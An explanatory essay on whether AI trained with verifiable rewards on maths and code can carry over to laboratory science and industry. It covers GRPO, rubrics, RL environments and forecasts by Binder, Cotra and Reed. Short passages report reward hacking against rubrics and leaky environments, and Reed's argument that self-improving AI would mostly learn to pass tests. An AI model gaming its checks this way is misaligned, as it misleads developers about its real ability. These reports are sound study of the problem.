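# Can AI trained on checkable digital tasks automate physical science?

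## How models learn from checkable tasks, and what an experiment demands

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of it, and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Over the past few years, their developers have relied increasingly on a further stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and a computer marks the results. This works best where marking is fast and exact, so models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming. Physical science is harder because a chemist or biologist learns whether an idea is right by making something and measuring it, which takes materials, instruments, manual work and time. How far skill gained in mathematics and programming can carry over to that work matters for medicine, industry and some arguments about how dangerous AI could become.

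### Learning from a score

A model is first trained on text, which gives it broad knowledge. Developers then usually show it worked examples to copy. NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* points out that training by copying rewards only the reference answer, even when a different answer, such as another program that also works, would be just as good.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from people who rank responses, or from a second model that stands in for them. Liam Fedus, who led this stage of training at OpenAI and now runs the laboratory company Periodic Labs, argues that rewards learned from people's preferences mostly capture style, intent and form,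 and respond only weakly to whether an answer is correct (interview reported in Sina, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026). A verifiable reward instead comes from an objective check, such as a unit test, which is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected one, or an exact-match comparison with a known answer (Verma, *What Broke & Why*, 2026).

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes several attempts at one problem. The attempts differ because the software picks each word partly at random from those the model rates as likely. A checker gives each attempt a score r, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score to get that attempt's advantage, A = r − mean. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts with a positive advantage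 more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y on problem x, the adjustment follows the average of A × ∇log π(y|x) over the group, apart from safeguards that keep any single step small.

Suppose the problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. The answer is 24, and two of eight attempts are correct.

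| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 18 | 24 | 12 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 36 | 23 | |
| Score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Advantage | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Training makes whatever reasoning led to 24 in attempts 2 and 6 more likely next time. The checker needed only the number 24, so nobody had to show the model how to count divisors.

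If all eight attempts fail, every score is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0, so the model does not change. The same happens if all eight succeed. Many versions of the algorithm also divide the advantages by the spread of the scores, but this doesn't help when the scores are all the same. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures as 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success on a single attempt. For groups of eight, this is 99% when p is 0.5 and at least 83.2% when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. *DRIFT* (2026) uses that 83.2% figure to identify problems of useful difficulty. The chance falls below 8% at p = 0.01 and below 1% at p = 0.001, so a model must already succeed occasionally for this method to improve it.

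This is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems, even with sixteen tries at each. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the lost signal lowered performance.

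To get around the problem, developers can give partial credit, or start the model off with the opening lines of a known solution, as *Max Out GRPO Signal* does. They can also sort the questions by difficulty in advance. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each of their science questions eight times. They discarded the 413,000 that it solved every time, and held back the harder ones until the model in training had mastered easier ones. These methods all need a checker, and often a reference solution too.

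### Labels, rubrics and environments

Most useful work has no ready-made checker. No program can take a legal memo or a research plan and return a 1 or a 0, so an industry has grown up to provide ways to grade such work.

Its older branch is data labelling, in which people are paid to turn their expertise into a training signal. The phrase used to mean tagging pictures and text. Now the workers are often professionals who write tasks and model answers, compare responses, and draw up marking schemes. At the upper end, lawyers earn $400 an hour (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a report by The Information summarised in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays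 roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its experts. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

Marking schemes, or rubrics, extend RL to questions whose answers can't be checked by a simple rule. Chen and colleagues collected about a million science questions, of which 461,000 had answers that such a rule could check and 545,000 did not. For each of the 545,000, they had an OpenAI model write a rubric of 7 to 20 yes-or-no items, sorted into essential points, important ones, optional ones and common mistakes. A small model then judged each attempt on every item. The reward was the total weight of the items satisfied divided by the total weight of all items. The correctness of the final answer had the most weight, so that an attempt could not make up for a wrong conclusion by collecting minor points.

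A rubric only approximates quality, so training can teach a model to satisfy the rubric rather than do better work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a case in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the version from before training. A stronger checker did not fix this, because the problem was what the rubric left out.

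The newer branch of the industry builds RL environments. An environment packages a task with the tools for attempting it and an automatic scorer, so that a model can practise it thousands of times. Environments are well suited to training agents, which are models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), where the tasks involve typing commands at a terminal, each environment is a folder with five parts: the instruction, the starting files, a reference solution that proves the task is possible, the test scripts, and limits on time and memory. Environments exist for science too. NVIDIA describes Aviary, a collection from the company Edison Scientific, in which agents search the literature, analyse biological data in a notebook and solve problems in planning how to copy genes, all on a computer.

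Building a good environment takes careful work. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes building a small one, in which a model must diagnose faulty settings for an AI training run. In an early version, background data in the prompt leaked the answers, and a model trained on that version would have learned to find the leak instead of diagnosing the settings. A crude keyword search scored a perfect 1.000 on it. After repairs, the same search scored 0.296.

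Demand for training environments has followed. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes buyers in China moving from labels to tasks, environments and checkers, about half a year behind Silicon Valley. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that builds environments (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that an imitation website for agents to practise on costs around $20,000 and that OpenAI bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

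Prices at the low end have fallen sharply, though. The software in *ClawEnvKit* (2026) used a language model to generate 1,040 environments for $80 in total. Such cheap environments may not be worth using. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a single task, at half a million tokens (word fragments) each, cost $480 in computing per training run, so a poor task wastes far more on computing than it saves on the task's price. Mechanize sells environments and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic is easy to check and the point about computing costs seems right.

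In both labelling and environments, someone who knows the work writes down once what a good result looks like, and software applies that judgement to any number of attempts. People disagree about how much a model learns beyond the task it practised, and some think each environment teaches one narrow skill.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematics shows how far a good checker can take a model. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of established results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, directing more than ten thousand agents for about 88 hours, had proved a breakdown result for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Cook (2026) reports in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI verified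 the 166-page proof in Lean in 17 hours, and estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. The estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes twenty times the effort of a textbook page, but there would still be a gap even if that guess were far off.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, also on 20 November.

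Lean (2026), in slides dated 4 June, describes a similar example from software. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression library, in the Lean language, and the new version passed the library's tests. The AI also proved that compressing and then decompressing any file within the size limit returns the original, whereas the tests check only a sample of cases.

These achievements do not show how much verifiable-reward training contributed on its own. Lean also filtered finished work, so a model could try many routes and keep whichever passed. People contributed too. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial late suggestion. Still, Fedus attributes the breakthrough in coding to verifiable rewards and longer reasoning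 when the model is used. The interviewer, Mercor's founder Brendan Foody, added that public code comes with a vast number of unit tests, which have no equivalent in most sciences.

### One experiment, from question to conclusion

A detergent maker whose enzyme stops working in hot water might ask whether changing one of the enzyme's amino acids would let it work at 60 °C.

| Step | What it involves here | Digital or physical |
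|---|---|---|
| Choose | Read earlier work, pick the change, plan the DNA, decide on controls | Digital |
| Prepare | Put the altered gene into bacteria, grow them, break them open, purify the enzyme | Physical |
| Handle | Put equal amounts into small tubes, heat them for set times, cool them | Physical |
| Measure | Add a substance that changes colour when the enzyme works, and read the colour in an instrument | Physical up to the sensor, digital after it |
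| Troubleshoot | Find out why a control failed, and repeat what went wrong | Both |
| Interpret | Compare repeats, estimate how fast activity falls, decide whether the difference is real | Digital |

Troubleshooting makes it hard to divide an experiment this neatly, with a language model handling the first and last steps and manual work in between. Suppose the unaltered enzyme, which should work at room temperature, shows no activity even before heating. The colour substance may have degraded, the purification may have failed, or a pipette may be delivering half the volume it is set to. A model can list these causes in seconds. Choosing among them means looking at the tubes, running a fresh control and perhaps growing the bacteria again, and what the experimenter sees along the way often changes the list.

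Much of what helps at this point is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled people use but have not written down. The written record also has other gaps. Fedus complains that two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, that a phrase like "we synthesised this material" leaves out an enormous number of choices, and that published work contains almost no failures. Fedus used this argument to raise money for building laboratories, but few experimenters would dispute the description.

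### What a single check costs

The enzyme measurement is also a checker, in that researchers can use it to separate good ideas from bad ones. It differs from the digital checkers in how long it takes, how much it costs and how often its results are misleading.

The proof checker is at one extreme. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that one program checked the whole exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds using 64 threads, and that an independently written one took 27 minutes 42 seconds using 80. A checker cannot establish whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant, so experts have to vet that separately. Checkers also have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. The Lean community responded with many independent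 checkers, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

Software tests are nearly as quick but less reliable. Huxiu reports that a spot check of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of programming skill, found substantial faults in 59.4% of them, and that OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. (The percentage describes the problems checked, not the whole set.)

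*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually good figures on rubric grading. Two working bankers judged each of 2,464 rubric items across 24 investment-banking tasks, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. The bankers agreed with each other on 92.1% of items. An automated checker that could open the spreadsheets and slides itself disagreed with the settled labels on 9.2% of items and cost $9.81 in total, or about 0.4 cents an item. Errors were most common on items that concerned visual presentation or required tracing a number from one file to another. Dücker and colleagues work at Handshake AI, which sells training data, and they did not test whether a more accurate checker produces a better-trained agent.

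| Checker | Time per check | Cost per check | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Minutes for the largest proofs (Sutherland), far less for short ones | Computing only | Almost none, if the statement is right |
| Software test | Usually seconds to minutes | Computing only | Bad tests reject good code or pass bad code |
| Rubric with a model as judge | Usually seconds to minutes | About 0.4 cents an item (Dücker and colleagues) | About 9% of items in banking tasks, plus whatever the rubric omits |
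| Simulator | Seconds to days, depending on detail | Computing, sometimes a great deal | Often repeatable, but wrong wherever its assumptions fail |
| Real measurement | Minutes for a reading, often days or weeks with preparation | Materials, instrument time and skilled labour | Varies between repeats, operators and laboratories |

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws the same contrast between mathematics, where a candidate solution takes almost no effort to verify, and biomedicine, where a test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

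The slowness of experiments matters because this training method needs so many graded attempts. Chen and colleagues needed eight attempts at each of about 1.4 million questions, or over 11 million graded attempts, just to sort their material before training began. A laboratory running a thousand one-day experiments at a time would take about 31 years to produce that many results. Any system that learns from experiments must therefore learn from far fewer results, or do most of its training with simulators and past data.

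Checking errors do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model cannot yet solve a problem, and the checker wrongly passes one bad attempt in ten. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 57% chance of at least one false pass, and when there is exactly one, that attempt earns an advantage of +0.875. The model can learn only a mistake from such a group. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training generally tolerates erroneous rewards. This is plausible when the errors are random and there are many groups, because the false passes then don't consistently favor any one mistake. It is less plausible when the errors come from a dirty instrument or a badly chosen control, which biases results in the same direction every time.

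A failed experiment is also harder to interpret than a failed proof. When Lean rejects a proof, the proof is defective, but if the altered enzyme shows no activity, the idea may be wrong or the purification may have gone badly. A score of 0 could therefore penalize a good idea because of a lab error.

### Three questions that need separate answers

People who ask whether AI will automate science often mean different things. Some are asking about scientific reasoning, meaning whether a system could choose the question, design the test, diagnose failures and draw the conclusion as well as a good researcher. AI could do this while people still did all the bench work, following its instructions. Zitnik envisions a more cautious arrangement, in which AI keeps checking hypotheses against incoming results and scientists decide which experiments to run.

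To automate laboratory work, machines would have to prepare, handle and measure samples, and recover when a cap sticks or a sample clumps. Pipetting robots already do some of this without any scientific reasoning, so laboratory automation can improve before AI reasoning does, and may not improve as a result of it.

The physical economy, which includes mines, chip factories, power stations, freight, construction and repair, is far larger than either. A fully automated laboratory would still buy its enzymes, plastic pipette tips and replacement pumps from companies that rely on human workers. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about reasoning, and a robot that can uncap an unfamiliar tube is evidence about laboratory work, but neither comes close to showing that machines could build and maintain the factory that makes the robot's motors.

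## The view that general ability will carry over to physical work

Some researchers expect the gap between digital and physical work to close without anyone automating laboratories, factories and building sites one at a time. They think a sufficiently capable general system would learn each kind of work roughly as a new employee does. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes this argument briefly in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) and at length in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the automation of AI research.

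### From remote work to operating machines

Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many meanings, as an AI that can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. The definition deliberately doesn't require a body. People already do plenty of physical work remotely, such as directing air traffic, building underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and operating on patients through surgical robots. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These machines are less dexterous than a human hand, but they do skilled work because a competent person controls them. Binder concludes that general-purpose robots mainly lack a good controller.

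The argument depends mostly on the next step. Doing every remote job, including mechanical engineering and animation, would take real-time control, spatial reasoning, a sense of how objects move, and the ability to learn on the job. Binder argues that a system with those skills could learn to run most machines the way people do. People usually become passable at unfamiliar controls within hours and proficient within months, and even the hardest machines take at most several thousand hours to master. Once one copy of an AI had learned a machine, its owner could install that skill in every similar machine, whereas human operators must each be trained.

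Large models are too slow to steer a gripper from moment to moment, so Binder expects a large model to decide what to do and a small, fast one to move the arm, as some robot systems already do. A grasp lasts only a second or two, so a fleet of arms or a simulator could practise it an enormous number of times to build dexterity. Binder doesn't think tacit knowledge is a special obstacle, because remote jobs involve it too, and a system that could do all of those jobs would already know how to pick it up.

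Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for decades, but they mostly repeat fixed motions in fixed positions. Setting one up costs several times as much as the arm, so companies use them for high-volume work that hardly varies. An AI that could see the parts, work out the process and handle rare failures would make the same arms worthwhile for much smaller jobs. Much the same should be true of pipetting robots in laboratories, where programming a new procedure can take longer than doing it once by hand.

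### How much of the work needs hands

Binder then asks how much physical industry needs a body. Binder starts with US input-output tables, government records of what each industry buys from every other, and replaces every worker in them with chips and robots at an estimated cost. Binder then works out which industries an economy would need if it existed only to build more of itself. Construction, machinery and metals dominate that economy, which has no need for waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers.

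Binder calls the remaining jobs the core. To see what they consist of, Binder uses O\*NET, a US database that breaks occupations down into detailed activities, and weights each activity by the number of people who do it. Finally, Binder sorts the activities by what it would take to automate them.

| Kind of task | Share of core labour | How Binder would automate it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible remotely | About 53% (the remainder) | AI does the paperwork, data collection and coordination |
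| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with an AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading a gauge or inspecting a part | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone or walking robot that carries them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and redesigned equipment |

Factory jobs account for half of the manual work (about 17% of all core labour), outdoor work such as construction for 32% (about 11%), and installation, maintenance and repair for 18% (about 6%). Binder considers factories the easiest to automate, because their owners can design variation out of them. Outdoor work is less predictable, but much of it is coarse and heavy, which suits machines. Repair is hardest, because breakdowns don't follow a routine and the faulty part is often in a cramped space designed for human arms. Binder answers that finding the fault is a mental task, which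 an AGI could do by definition, and that new equipment could have modules that a robot swaps out and repairs on a bench.

Binder concedes that if industry had to automate everything today, it would probably fail at a few per cent of the tasks. These include work done by feel because nobody can see, such as reaching a connector behind a flange, and routing floppy things, such as the bundles of wires in a car. They also include the most dexterous handling, although Binder and some roboticists disagree about how much good hands matter. A larger share of tasks could be automated only awkwardly in workplaces built for people.

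Binder argues that production need not be held back much if people must still do a small share of the tasks. If that share is one task in twenty, and everyone who used to do the other nineteen moves to that one, output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee raises the practical problem that the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile.

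The percentages show roughly how the work divides, but they are not precise measurements. They rest on Binder's own sorting of activities, and for construction Binder judged that the tasks look automatable on the whole, rather than grading each one. O\*NET also separates tasks that a worker does together. A technician who hears a pump labouring, glances at the gauge and tightens a fitting has done a perceptual task, a mental one and a manual one within a few seconds, and getting three machines to do the same might take some effort. Nor does a task's share of labour show how important it is. Repairs may be a small part of the work, but a plant can stand idle until they are finished.

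### Production can grow without new science

Standard economics holds that rich countries grow through new ideas, but this assumes that nobody can manufacture workers. An economy that could build its own workers would grow by making more of everything with existing methods, and Binder estimates that its output could double roughly every year. That estimate doesn't depend on whether AI can make discoveries.

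So success or failure at automating science would not settle whether AI can automate industry, since a system that does research poorly might still run a steel mill. Binder's argument also establishes less about science than it first appears to. It assumes an AI that can do all remote work, which already includes most of a scientist's reasoning, such as reading, planning, analysing and writing. Binder adds a reason to think that AI would then automate bench work too.

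The reason is fairly good for bench work. Laboratories are more like factories than building sites because they are indoors, the objects are light, and the owner can rearrange the room or buy equipment that suits a robot. But exceptions are harder to interpret than in a factory, where people know what the product should look like and anything else is a fault. If an enzyme behaves strangely in a laboratory, the cause may be a dirty tube or something new, and the robot's controller has to work out which.

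Industry would still need some experiments. Binder acknowledges that someone would first have to design machines for the job, such as arms that survive mud and weather, but calls this ordinary engineering that could continue while factories were already expanding. This work is probably easier than frontier science, but engineers would still have to build prototypes, break them and try again. They would be relying on the same kind of slow physical feedback that makes experiments hard to learn from.

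### Cotra's route through AI research

Cotra's argument does not require a system that can already do every remote job. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she distinguishes three milestones in automating a sector that people tend to confuse. Let Y be the sector's output when people and AI work together, A its output if all the people stopped working, and H its output if all the AI systems stopped.

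| Milestone | Condition | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | A > 0 | AI alone makes some progress, however slow | Machines alone keep some chips and power coming |
| Parity | A > H | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI would hurt more than losing the workers |
| Supremacy | A > Y | Research would speed up without people | Production would rise without people |

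AI production here means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chip factories, the factories that equip them, and power plants. Farming shows why Cotra wants the distinctions. Modern yields would fall by well over 90% without machinery, so H is small. But if every farm worker stopped, the tractors would sit idle, so A is zero and farming has not reached even adequacy. Chess is the opposite case, because a person who joins a computer's team can only slow it down.

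Cotra thinks that today's AI agents, left alone to do AI research, would probably get badly stuck within weeks. But she would not be very surprised if adequacy had already arrived unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to a system that could only just manage it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, as the equivalent of millions of AI researchers speeds up progress.

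Cotra argues that the systems this process produces would probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. After that, automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

By a rough calculation, the busy laboratory imagined earlier would need about 31 years to produce as many results as Chen and colleagues used just to sort their questions. If a system could learn from a hundredth as many results, the laboratory could produce them in under four months, and a thousandth would take 11 days. People show that such learning is possible, since they learn to use a pipette in far fewer than a million attempts.

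This is also the most direct path yet proposed from checkable tasks to physical science. Much of AI research is itself checkable digital work, since a researcher can change the training method, run it, and measure whether the model improves. Models that are strong in code and weak nearly everywhere else could therefore still help invent a better learning method. Nobody has shown that such a method would carry over to physical work. An AI researcher can test it quickly on games, simulators and software tasks, but needs a real robot to find out whether it also learns quickly from physical experience. A method that exploits the regularities of a simulator could look excellent until it is tested on a robot.

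Cotra's forecast rests only partly on this step. In the debate with Lee, she says she also expects companies to automate physical work directly while AI research advances. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess with special-purpose methods, but AI became able to code, converse and write essays at about the same time, once developers trained models on a very broad range of material. She expects AI to become able to do physical tasks in the same way.

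### What today's uneven models add

Some parts of the case need no advance in AI. Remote operators have shown that imperfect machines can do skilled work, and anyone can check the task shares against government data. But to turn those shares into automation, an AI would have to do the remote jobs, diagnose breakdowns, notice when a process goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, and tell engineers why a robot design is failing. Each of these takes something like a competent person's general ability. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems are "not close to AGI", and reported failing to automate his own job. Someone who reposted an interview with Binder, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes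 full automation as an assumption about technology.

The definition is also ambiguous. If "all remote work" includes flying drones and steering surgical robots, an AGI can operate machines by definition, and no inference is needed. If it means office work, the inference depends on the skills that office work requires, which include some of the skills on Binder's list more than others. A mechanical engineer needs spatial reasoning and a feel for how parts move. But very little desk work requires a correct response within a tenth of a second. Even an animator, who works with motion, can spend an afternoon on two seconds of film. The inference is therefore weakest for real-time control.

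AI's uneven abilities also make it harder to judge how near AGI is. In one article, Binder reports both that he failed to automate his own job and that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* limits its claim about software engineering (SWE) to tasks whose results are easy to check. If judgement and learning on the job are the last remote-work skills that AI acquires, spectacular results in mathematics would be poor evidence that AGI was near, even if Binder is entirely correct about what an AGI would do.

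Robot tests allow a more direct check, because language models can now control robots by writing code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes close to testing Binder's picture of a person at unfamiliar controls. Each model got five practice episodes per task with a simulated humanoid, kept only its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they got no laundry into the washing machine. The simulated robot's three-fingered hands may be part of the reason, and having a person control the same robot would show how much the hands matter.

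AI models have begun to handle soft objects, which Binder lists among the hardest, on real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, in which models controlling a two-armed robot attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Wiring a car is much harder than unfolding a T-shirt, but Binder's list of hard tasks may be getting shorter.

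Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) has the most useful evidence on whether this skill comes from general ability. Playground, which evaluates robot-control models, compared 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between their coding skill and their skill with robots. One would expect this if general ability carried over, but it may also be that developers with more money and computing power build models that are better at everything. Language models also hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

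Among the newest leading models, robot ratings do not closely follow coding scores. In Playground's ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which means about nine times the odds. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by just 70 points. Playground suspects that some developers have been training their models specifically for robots, though public results cannot confirm it. If so, general ability gives a model a strong start, but developers still have to add physical practice to improve its robot performance further.

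Current models are also too slow and expensive to meet Binder's condition that AGI be competitive with human labour. On the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, Playground found that the top language model fully completed about one in ten, and that each success took around 30 minutes and $115 of computing. At Binder's rate of $30 an hour, half an hour of a person's time costs $15. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Kai Williams (2026) describes the earlier GPT-6 Astra pausing for seconds at a time to plan its next movement. The roboticists Williams interviewed disagreed about whether such models would replace specialised ones or still need a small, fast model on board the robot, but Binder's division of labour allows for either.

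Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* observes that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research or marketing. Their rapid growth in numbers is therefore weak evidence of demand for robots that can do a job. The shortage of buyers who want them for practical work fits Binder and Cotra's belief that robots lack the right controller, but robots with poor bodies would also attract few such buyers.

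Cotra told Lee that complete stagnation in general-purpose robotics would make her push her forecast later, but the 2026 results show progress. Lee's worry about tacit knowledge is harder to dismiss. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Binder is right that office jobs also involve unwritten knowledge, but an AI can learn an office's habits by reading its messages, whereas nobody may ever have written down how a particular etching machine behaves on a humid day.

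Cotra replies that future systems may be good enough at experimenting to work such things out for themselves, or that companies will have trained AI on those specialists' jobs beforehand because it is profitable. The second reply relies on direct practice, so it gives up some of the claim that general ability is enough. The first is challenged by an idea that Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan suggests that self-driving cars and similar systems may have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Developers would then have to wait for the failures, and the public would have to put up with them. A system that learned from less data would need fewer failures, but some of them would still have to happen on real equipment.

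## The view that models improve only where they can practise

Cotra expects automated AI researchers to produce systems that learn quickly, and expects those systems to pick up physical work easily. The writer Tom Reed, in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), thinks this overlooks the main difficulty, which is that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research and that superintelligence is possible. But he doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Reed predicts that an isolated AI improving itself against tests would seem to be nearing superintelligence while mostly learning to pass the tests.

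### Reed's premises

Reed starts from the claim that people and models get good at most things only by practising them. He points to models that outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law. This gap is easier to explain if models are good at whatever their training covered than if they are accumulating a single general intelligence.

He then argues that AI companies lack the material for practising most things. He suspects that no company has data that would show which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He asks how far coding models would have got with today's talent and computing power if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other work is in that position now.

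Even if future models need less data, they will still need some, because a more efficient learner only gets more out of the data it has. Where there are no data, even a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would not help. Reed argues that past gains in efficiency seem to have come more from better data than from better algorithms.

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that a company could simulate the missing practice. First, automated researchers couldn't tell whether a model had improved at a skill unless they could compare it with the real thing. Second, success in many fields depends on what customers, voters or rivals want, which they reveal only by acting. Reed takes the second reason from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that market information doesn't exist anywhere until people trade. On this view, no simulator could contain it. Reed calls this part of the argument more speculative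 than the rest.

He concludes that broad ability will come from putting AI to work across the economy and collecting the results, which is slow and expensive. In a footnote he allows that an AI company could instead recreate parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors.

### Text that describes a task and text that is the task

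Models trained on a lot of writing about a task can still be bad at it. Reed explains this by distinguishing text that describes a task from text that is the task itself. A public code repository contains the programmer's product, often with every change that led to it. A biography of a president doesn't record the steps by which someone else could become one. Reed thinks that for most work, the training text consists of description, commentary and advice, so a model that learns to predict it learns to produce advice that looks good.

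Applied to the enzyme experiment and its digital neighbours, the distinction gives roughly this picture.

| Work | What the public record usually contains | Is that the work itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program | The code, its history of changes, often its tests | Yes |
| Proving a theorem | The finished proof | Mostly, though the failed attempts are missing |
| Analysing measurements | Sometimes the data and the analysis code | In part |
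| Purifying an enzyme | A paragraph about the method | No |
| Working out why a control failed | Usually nothing | No |

This view predicts fast progress in code and slow progress in laboratory work, as has happened so far. But it doesn't simply separate digital work from physical work. People negotiate investments by email and video call, yet Reed observes that nobody has published a collection of funding rounds comparable to GitHub's collection of code. Some physical science, by contrast, has excellent records. Ben Reinhardt notes in *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from a meticulously gathered database of structures.

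Reed compares today's training to teaching AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from chess commentary instead of games. The comparison fits his argument imperfectly, because AlphaZero needed no human games either. It played against itself, and the rules determined who won. Code and mathematics also have fast, exact checkers, so models may have progressed rapidly there because the written record contains the task itself or because a computer can mark new attempts. Both explanations predict that models will struggle with laboratory work, but they suggest different remedies. Filming skilled experimenters would help a great deal if models lack a record of the task, but if they lack a way to have their attempts marked, someone has to run the experiments.

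### Buying skill one task at a time

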